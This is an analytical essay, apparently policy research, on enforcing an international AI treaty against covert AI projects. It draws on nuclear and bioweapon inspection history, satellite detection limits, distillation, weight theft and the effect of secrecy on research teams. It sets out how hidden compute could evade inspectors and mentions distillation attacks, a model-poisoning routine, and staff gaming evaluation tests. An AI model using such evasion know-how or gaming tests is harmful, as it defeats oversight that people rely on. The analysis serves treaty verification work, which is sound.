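Purchasing records eventually undermined Iraq's story. UNSCOM learned from supplier countries that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which microbes grow. Iraq said it was for hospital laboratories, but those used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the supply would have lasted nearly two centuries, but growth medium keeps for only a few years. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it could not account for about 17 tonnes.

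Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in August. UNSCOM had the plant demolished the following year.

UNSCOM therefore took almost four years to establish what Al Hakam was for, even though Iraq had just lost a war and inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere. The decisive evidence came from outside the plant, first from suppliers and then from an insider. If a data center is as ambiguous as a fermenter, AI inspectors would have to rely on the same kinds of evidence, with chip sales records as the closest equivalent to the growth medium invoices.

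### Data centers from above

A large data center uses far too much electricity to pass for a small business such as a restaurant. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips need up to about 130 megawatts before cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of one kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 megawatts. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has room for 200,000 AI chips and a planned supply of 300 megawatts, or 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

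Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat. Colossus at full power gives off more heat than a 250-megawatt plutonium reactor, and satellites could detect that heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, mostly because sites of that size need large chillers or cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks unusual.

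The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source project, an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample apparently had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

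The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concluded that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations analysts don't already know, even at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The buildings may look too generic to identify.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because recognising data centers in a set of pictures is easier than searching a country for them. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. Analysts would have to check 1,000 false alarms to find one hidden site. A list of declared data centers would let them ignore the sites on it, but they would still have to check the factories and warehouses that the classifier had mistaken for data centers.

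The FAS study shows what photographs can add once analysts know the location. Its first case was a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images showed construction yards there in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel did not look nearly complete until August. Khazna had also promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

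In the other case, Colossus, the analyst could pick out substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and chillers. Aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though xAI had permission for only 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is too wide to show whether a company has added 50,000 chips.

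Photographs could not show the number or type of chips, or what they were used for. They were most informative during construction, when they could show the floor layout for server racks. Once a site is finished, cars in the parking lot may be the only visible sign of activity, and they show only that staff are probably there. A thermal imaging satellite launched in March 2026, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, might reveal whether a data center is running, but it can't show what the data center is computing.

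### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They ask which task would become impossible first if better algorithms kept lowering the compute needed for a violation.

Their answer is the search for hidden sites. Inspectors can watch a monitored chip whether it sits with 100 others or 100,000, and the few companies that make new chips would be just as easy to follow. But a smaller hidden site looks more ordinary, and there are more legitimate sites like it:

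| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital's or hotel's | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Like a small shop's or office's | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the top and bottom rows come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They are probably too low, partly because the study had poor data on China. Electricity records don't make the search much easier, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States.

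These limits also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think it would be difficult at the upper end. They say they haven't investigated deliberate concealment in much depth.

The hidden project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents, so it would need at least five of the largest sites in that range or fifty of the smallest. Each additional site is another chance of discovery. If each of fifty sites independently had a 5% risk of being discovered in a year, the chance of at least one discovery would be 92%. One discovery would also help inspectors find the other sites.

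Enrichment has already gone through a similar change. Intelligence officers who knew only the plant at Oak Ridge would have looked for enormous buildings with their own power stations and missed a centrifuge plant. A data center with 100,000 H100s is about as conspicuous as the old diffusion plants were, while one with 1,000 is closer to Kemp's cafeteria. A covert AI project's site would therefore expose it more than a centrifuge program's would if the project needed hundreds of megawatts, but little or not at all if it needed only one.

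Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centers, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

### Proving what happened inside

Even if a government let inspectors into a suspicious data center, the chips and cables they saw could belong to any cloud company. The same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one week and to answer customers' questions the next.

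Nuclear inspectors can usually check records against physical evidence. After South Africa dismantled its six bombs, the IAEA used the enrichment plant's old operating records to recalculate its daily output. This implied that the waste uranium contained much more uranium-235 than the official accounts recorded, and measurements confirmed it. The finding helped the agency conclude that no bomb material was missing, with an uncertainty of less than 25 kilograms, or about 5% of the total. For some plutonium reactors, scientists can use impurities in the graphite core to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has ever made, possibly to within 2%.

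A data center's only waste is heat, and its records are electronic. According to the National Academies, forensic experts can test whether old paper records are authentic, but electronic records may be impossible to authenticate.

Electricity use sets an upper limit on how much computing took place. The 10-megawatt site in the table, running at full speed for a year, could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A single run above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty could take as little as 0.3% of that, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the site's computing to clear it. Under a limit of 10^27, electricity records alone would clear the site for that year, because it couldn't have reached the limit even if it had spent the whole year on one run. The lack of a physical trace therefore matters far more under a strict treaty than under a loose one.

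Wasil and colleagues think energy readings may reveal only large violations, and that inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorized training run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish different kinds of work when a government is trying to deceive inspectors. They discuss having inspectors repeat part of the declared work to check that the results match, but this requires a data center that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that a site could run finished models but not train large new ones efficiently. This would make violations harder to commit, but it wouldn't help inspectors prove past ones.

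Wood and colleagues warned that a civilian centrifuge plant could start producing weapon-grade uranium within days, before other governments had time to respond. A data center could switch to forbidden work as soon as its operators loaded the program. Inspectors who arrived late could still prove a violation at the centrifuge plant because it would be contaminated, but they might find no proof at the data center.

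Detection of covert AI development may improve, as nuclear detection did after the discovery of Iraq's program. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that detection tools have tended to advance in bursts after such crises. Most tools for inspecting data centers are still proposals.

A treaty can avoid some of the problem by banning undeclared sites as well as forbidden computing. MIRI's draft does this, so an inspector who found 10,000 undeclared chips would not need to show what they had been used for. The Fordow enrichment plant caused a crisis before it had enriched anything, because Iran had built it in secret. Al Hakam took years to resolve because Iraq said it was a feed factory, which was legal. But the ban doesn't help with declared sites, and a treaty that left commercial AI running would leave thousands of those with a legitimate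 use for their chips.

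## Software that can be copied and research that is public

A hidden data center has less computing to do when other people have already done some of the work. Iraq could read old American papers on electromagnetic separation, but it still had to build the separators and enrich the uranium itself. An AI project can obtain work that is much closer to finished, through published papers, downloadable models, the outputs of other companies' models, and theft.

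The need for secrecy does little to keep a covert AI project from using most public research and software that can be copied. Iraq's agents needed a cover story for many of their purchases for its weapons programs, but anyone can download a published paper or model without giving a reason. The dispute is mostly about how far this borrowed work can take a project, and whether a treaty would cut off access to it.

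### Copying a design and copying a model

A. Q. Khan worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, but Pakistan didn't enrich enough uranium for a bomb until roughly the mid-1980s. Iran started with Khan's designs and some parts, and took more than a decade to reach the first enrichment test it later admitted. Besides designs, a centrifuge program needs special materials and the skill to make a rotor that spins for years without breaking.

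Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't have to build the model. They can load the weights onto suitable chips and have the same model as its developer, usually within hours or days. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable disk.

Taking weights is therefore more like stealing a bomb than a bomb design. But weights don't show how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed. Building a better model also requires the methods, and stolen methods are more like Khan's drawings. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar point to a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). He said that the most advanced lithography machines are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and that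 keeping one running takes decades of experience. He added that companies are now writing down more of that experience so that AI agents can use it, which gives thieves more to take.

### Published methods

The best count of how much a strong AI developer borrows comes from MIRI's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 techniques used in the main training phase of two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek invented five of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3 and took the other 12 from other people's published work. The true outside share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. However, the count treats all techniques as equally important and leaves out companies that keep their methods private.

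Borrowing can also be quick. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several other companies built their own within months. OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked, but these companies learned from its release, among other things, that the approach was effective.

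Published methods can also reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about the same or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which covers only the training of the final model.

Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of a rival's compute can make up the difference by copying ideas, because the rival can copy ideas too. A company that copies also needs perhaps three months to train a new model, and its rivals keep working in the meantime.

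Unlike the companies Epoch AI had in mind, a covert project publishes nothing. This probably helps it a little with ideas that people write down, because it can read its rivals' papers without giving them anything back. But secrecy probably hurts it with ideas that spread through gossip or when researchers change jobs, because fewer of those would reach it.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate was based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

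The lag depends on what Epoch AI compares, as its other estimates, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a separate comparison of countries, show:

| Comparison | Average lag |
| --- | --- |
| Open models behind closed ones, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones in cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
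| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

These numbers may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the May estimate, open models would be nearly eight months behind. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because the testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade their performance.

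The strongest open models have also improved since May. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Only ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The index and Amodei's estimate measure different things, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the cyber lag is within his range. But the models are clearly useful for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas they thought nobody had used DeepSeek's earlier R1 for valuable work.

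A covert project that only downloaded open models would be perhaps four to eight months behind the public frontier. It would also start with models that exceed some proposed treaty limits on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

Downloading the model saves a small project more time than a large one. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could do the computing for its final training run in about a week, while 100 would need nearly two years. A large project saves mainly on experiments, which usually cost a developer more than the final run.

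Companies might stop giving their best models away even without a treaty. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that Chinese developers are already keeping their best models private. Epoch AI sees signs of this at Alibaba, but notes that companies have switched both from open to closed releases and from closed to open.

### Training on another model's answers

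A developer can also send questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling the company's model, Claude, without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints about Chinese developers.

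The companies making these accusations compete with the accused, and Anthropic also wants tighter export controls. Lohn names three statutes that might cover the practice but says it isn't clear that American law prohibits it.

The evidence suggests that distillation helps, but only up to a point. In one test, researchers used answers from DeepSeek-R1 to train smaller models. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the trained models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation doesn't take very much text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

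Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A model trained this way may do well on standard tests and worse elsewhere, and it usually still needs a long period of trial-and-error learning. Anthropic gives distillation more weight, listing it with smuggled and rented chips among the main reasons Chinese companies have stayed close. Interconnects, however, argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3.

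Distillation is harder to hide than reading papers because the questions go to a company that keeps records. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular developers. A government could avoid this by using answers that its commercial companies had already collected, but it would have to tell someone at those companies. Companies can also refuse to sell access to their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, so outsiders couldn't distill it.

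### Theft

Lohn thinks that decision gave China a stronger reason to steal, because theft is the only way for it to learn what Mythos can do. Chinese hackers took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. Lohn sees less hope that Beijing will hold back now than there was a decade ago.

There seems to be no public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. The known cases are less serious. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. In spring 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked. According to Lohn, the code included a routine for poisoning models that tried to copy Anthropic's product.

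The shortage of known thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the victim may never notice, whereas stolen uranium leaves a gap in the accounts. Scher (2026), in the MIRI paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that leaked model weights would greatly speed up covert projects. To prevent theft, it proposes keeping research computers in data centers that let out only about a megabyte of data a second. A thief using the whole connection could extract a one-terabyte model in about 12 days. In practice, the thief would have to share the connection with other users. The thief would also have to disguise the file, because the plan calls for a public database that keeps a copy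 of everything that leaves. The limit doesn't protect the finished weights once they go to the separate data centers that serve customers, so those data centers need to be secure too.

### How little hardware new ideas have needed

Chip controls are supposed to slow down a project that has to discover techniques itself because it can't copy them. Barnett tested this by estimating how much compute researchers had used for the experiments behind the 36 techniques in his study. His study is the source of MIRI's finding that about two-thirds needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. Half could have been developed on eight H100s. A quarter were faster ways to do calculations whose answers researchers already knew, so they needed almost no computing to develop, though some took large clusters to try out.

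Sixteen H100s is also the largest group of chips that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites. They fit in two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster half that size. If the past is a guide, a cheater could develop most new techniques without breaking the chip limit. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

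However, a technique that works in a small test may fail in a large model. Scher cites AI developers who report that many promising ideas fail this way, and research showing that some of the most important techniques have different effects at different scales. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and a single H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original 2017 paper in about 11 hours at full speed. But the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model, so someone limited to small tests would have underestimated it.

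Barnett lists other reasons to expect the research to need more compute. He counted only published experiments, so he missed failures and most of the later work to confirm that a technique holds up in large models. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably waste less, so the minimum could be lower than what the published experiments used.

The requirements are also rising. Among techniques that needed a meaningful amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. By 2028 the typical new technique would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, or 12 days of those chips running at full speed. That is too much for most people working on their own. But a state with 10,000 chips, the low end of MIRI's guess about how many will escape monitoring, could run ten such projects at once.

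Anthropic argues that compute matters more than this suggests, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more. That fits how companies spend their money, but Anthropic has plenty of chips and an interest in keeping them from its rivals. Scher says it is not publicly known how much a lack of compute slows frontier research.

Chip controls therefore seem weak against the early stage of research and stronger against the testing that follows. They would slow a hidden project with thousands of chips much more than one with hundreds of thousands.

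### How a treaty changes what a cheater can borrow

A covert project could still use everything published before a halt, including open models, but little new research would be published afterwards. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, worldwide effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. The project would then have to make most further advances itself. This raises the secrecy penalty, because without a treaty the same state could work openly and keep drawing on everyone else's research.

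A treaty could also let research continue but restrict what people publish. Scher suggests having inspectors review sensitive work before publication, and points to the American law that treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it. But a useful AI method may be short enough to memorise, and a government can secure model weights more easily than it can stop a researcher from remembering an idea.

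The *AI 2040* plan instead makes companies publish nearly all their methods. The AI Futures Project compared this with two arrangements with more secrecy, and guessed what share of new algorithms would leak under each. The last column of the table adds a calculation based on those guesses. It shows how fast research could go, relative to full speed, without more leaking than under the strictest arrangement at full speed.

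| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share leaked | Pace that leaks as much as strict secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total transparency | The public | 67% | 21% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors who come and go, plus readers of edited reports | 47% | 30% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | 14% | 100% |

If the guesses are right, a treaty that cut algorithmic progress to about a fifth of its normal speed could allow almost everything to be published and still give a cheater no more than strict secrecy would. The authors rely on this, and say their main protection against leaks is to stop companies from developing new secrets at all. They also want any remaining progress to be hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training exercises or software built around particular chips. But they describe the percentages as very rough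 and say they aren't security experts.

The plan allows the extra leakage on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger worry than covert projects, and that outsiders need to see the research to judge whether it is safe. It also lets members of the public rent time in the research data centers and run experiments on new models. A covert project could send researchers there as ordinary customers, although anyone could read the records of what they did.

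*Additional research for Plan A* raises the possibility of limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce. But this would probably help a cheater more, because new methods would keep becoming public and each one would make the cheater's hidden chips more productive.

### Checking that research has stopped

Scher's paper looks at how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, without settling which kinds. It describes 28 measures, some of which, such as educating researchers, aren't verification in the usual sense. The measures fall into four groups, which target covert projects, declared companies, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and methods.

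Declared companies are the easiest to check. They could register research plans in advance, and an AI system could read their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test new models and investigate any that performed better than their declared compute and methods could explain. Such a result wouldn't prove cheating, because nobody can predict precisely how good a model will be.

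Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against covert projects. Treaties already provide some of the other tools. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no government has ever used that right.

Scher also supports MIRI's earlier proposal to check the code of training runs on monitored chips. These checks would make it harder for a cheater to develop a technique on a small hidden cluster and then use it to train a large model in a legal data center. They would not affect a project with enough hidden chips to train a large model, such as the one in *AI 2040*.

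Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects them to become a bigger one as AI takes over more of the research. A covert project today needs expert staff as well as chips. Once a model can do the research, a project with a copy could run many AI researchers on its hidden chips, and inspectors could learn much less by watching human experts. Scher therefore wants governments to stop companies from building such models, or at least to stop the weights from spreading. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data.

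### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to imitate a covert project. MIRI's team has discussed a supervised "shadow" project limited to the chips a cheater might hide, but is unsure whether it would be wise because it would continue dangerous research. A safer version could try to reproduce something frontier companies achieved a year or two ago. One team would get 10,000 chips and every paper and open model available at the time, and another would get the same number of chips but no open models or papers from the preceding year. If the first team caught up much faster, it would mean that borrowed work matters a great deal and that a halt would badly hurt a covert project. The organisers would need staff who didn't already know how the companies had done it, and such people would be hard to find in a small field.

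Barnett suggests a less ambitious step, which is to ask researchers how much compute they use on failed experiments. Their answers would show how far his figures understate the total. If the total were two or three times the published amount, finding new ideas would still take little compute, and chip controls would do little to prevent it. If it were a hundred times, even a hidden project with 10,000 chips would struggle to find its own ideas. Knowing how much of that compute goes to confirming ideas at large scale would also help, because a hidden project would find that part hardest to avoid.

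## Skills, staff and management under secrecy

Published papers often leave out details that people need to repeat the research. Those who have done the work can usually supply them, but a covert project struggles to hire or consult such people. By one account, this handicap held back biological weapons programs more than any shortage of material. It would probably slow a covert AI project too, but by less, because companies already employ many people with the right skills. If AI agents take over the research, much of the handicap could disappear.

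### What documents leave out

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be written down, stored and copied. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so people mostly pick it up by working together. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that bomb designers depend on tacit knowledge so heavily that a world that stopped designing nuclear weapons would partly forget how. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), suggests that a gap of about two generations might be enough.

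Much of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 physicists understood the idea well enough for one of them to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the director, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

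Many of the extra people did jobs that had seemed simple at first. The physicists had expected the military to supply a gun that would fire one piece of uranium into another. No existing gun met the limits on speed, size and weight, so Los Alamos designed most of the gun itself. The staff also had to learn how to refine and shape the uranium, which meant designing crucibles and vacuum furnaces. The laboratory hired an entomologist to study plutonium because biologists knew how to handle tiny samples.

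Not all of this was tacit knowledge. In 1944 measurements showed that plutonium made in reactors released too many stray neutrons for the gun design, and Los Alamos abandoned its plutonium gun that July. The problem came as a surprise, but later teams could read about it. The laboratory also grew partly because it took on plutonium purification. The staff numbers therefore show that the physicists badly underestimated the work, but they are weaker evidence of how much of it a later team would have to repeat.

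In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a long description and a detailed diagram of the type of bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the two countries' programs looked more like reinvention than copying.

An obvious objection is that five states besides the United States had tested a bomb by 1995, even though governments tried to stop experts from moving between programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that these states had to work out much of the design for themselves. They call their evidence strong but not conclusive, and concede that newcomers benefit from knowing roughly how hard the task is, that experience from civilian nuclear power or other weapons can help, and that someone might find a simple route to a crude bomb.

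The concession about civilian experience matters most for AI, because commercial companies train large models as their ordinary business, whereas no civilian industry designs atomic bombs. A government with such companies could move a whole experienced team into a hidden project, which Iraq could not have done. A state without them would be closer to Iraq's position, with the papers and the open models but few people who had trained a large model.

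### How hiding damages a team

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University found similar problems in biological weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that hiding a program makes them worse because it restricts how knowledge spreads. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programs, partly through interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, reviewed the book, and she replied to them. The table draws on that exchange:

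| Program | Legal status | Result | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Legal until it signed the 1972 treaty | Tested several biological bombs, but none that suited the military | Low priority, poor coordination |
| Soviet Union | Banned and hidden after 1972 | Weapons from traditional germs, none from genetically engineered ones | Scattered teams, political interference, faked results |
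| Iraq | Hidden | No weapon that could cause mass casualties | Loyalists in place of scientists, violent interference |
| South Africa | Hidden | Assassination weapons only | A director who diverted resources for personal gain |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Hidden | No working weapon | Lack of expertise, lost skills |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that microbes, being alive, change and respond to small differences in handling, so a result often depends on habits that a team has never written down. One influenza experiment took ten years to prepare and four more to run, but the published paper was eight pages long. Both superpowers had delays and repeated failures when they moved production to a different site or team.

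Hiding a program forces choices that make its work harder. Aum Shinrikyo lost skills when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Soviet planners built sites far apart, and because of secrecy and fragmentation, a discovery at one site often didn't reach the others. Hidden programs also tend to choose people for their loyalty, and few outsiders can notice the programs' mistakes.

The Soviet program is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much secrecy hinders a weapons program, because the same state worked on biological weapons before and after the 1972 ban. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier. After 1972 it expanded enormously, but in twenty years it never produced a weapon from a genetically engineered microbe.

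The comparison is imperfect because the later task was harder. The earlier program was also secret and badly run. The hidden one did finish developing its anthrax production process in the early 1980s. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers, thought the Soviet program had too many problems to show whether genetic engineering would help a better-run one. The same doubt applies to using the program to measure the effects of secrecy.

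Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, complained that the book never clearly defines success. He thought the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing toward the city. A program could therefore fail by military standards and still be extremely dangerous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with an unfinished product, and that a weapon also needs a delivery system that keeps the germs alive. Hymans's point seems more important for AI, because a covert project might fall well short of its goal and still produce a model that could do great harm.

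### Bad management with or without secrecy

Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) attributes much of the delay in nuclear programs to poor management. In the roundtable, Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that the states that most want nuclear weapons are often the least able to build them, because their leaders violate the norms of scientific work. Scientists need considerable freedom, clear goals and enough resources. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya describes how, without these, frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic reports of progress.

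Hymans applied the same idea to biological weapons. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime soon replaced them with members of the ruling party. He suggested that the Soviet program did better because it was so large and fragmented that its scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed. The secret police, the Communist Party and the state trade unions had people in every Soviet facility, so the scientists were far from free. South Africa's program was completely free of political and military control, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself. She thinks several factors together decide whether a program succeeds.

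The dispute matters because mismanagement counts toward the secrecy penalty only if hiding caused it, as when people are chosen for loyalty or scattered across sites. If Hymans is right, much of Iraq's delay had causes other than secrecy, and a well-run state with good AI companies would lose less than Iraq did.

AI managers would also find it harder to fool their superiors. Iraqi officials couldn't easily check a claim that a laboratory had enriched uranium, but anyone with access to a model can test it. Staff could still train a model to do well on the tests their superiors used.

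### Security in AI laboratories

A covert AI project would probably isolate its staff from the outside world and from each other. The best available description of this comes from work on protecting American laboratories against theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level security scale by RAND researchers. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable state hacking agencies, which have more than 1,000 staff.

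Protecting a covert AI project could involve guarded buildings, computers with no outside connection, and teams barred from each other's areas. After Edward Snowden leaked its documents, the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve risky actions and monitoring staff for unusual behaviour. A standard government background check takes months or years. By one measure, almost half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, so an American project might be unable to get clearance for many of the people it wanted.

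Staff may also refuse to work under secrecy. Dean Ball, a researcher then at George Mason University, said that engineers told to move to rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks the problem is smaller because most laboratory work doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model, so the strictest rules would bind only small groups. He doesn't estimate how much those rules would slow research.

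The difference between these views could be large. Suppose strict rules halve the output of everyone they cover. If they cover a tenth of the researchers, the laboratory loses 5% of its output, and a project takes about 5% longer. If they cover everyone, it takes twice as long.

A covert project would be closer to the second case. It has to hide that it exists, whereas Nevo was describing how to protect a file. Even an electrician with no access to the weights could reveal the project. All the staff would need a cover story, and some would have to live apart from friends and former colleagues.

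Leading AI companies already keep many of their training methods secret, and their staff can't discuss much of their work with outsiders. Secrecy therefore puts a covert project at less of a disadvantage than it would if these companies worked openly. The remaining disadvantage comes from restricted hiring and from any limits on sharing information within the project.

The Manhattan Project shows that a program can be kept secret from outsiders without many barriers between its own teams. Montgomery credits Oppenheimer with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and encouraging the different parts of the program to work together, even though Los Alamos residents had almost no contact with the outside world. A government could try the same with AI by putting everyone in one isolated place. But chips are harder to find when they are spread among many small data centers, and if the staff are spread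 out too, they learn less from each other. Remote access to the chips would ease this conflict, but it would create network traffic that a foreign agency might notice.

### A few hundred experts

A covert project also needs people whose disappearance nobody will question. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and between a few million and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge.

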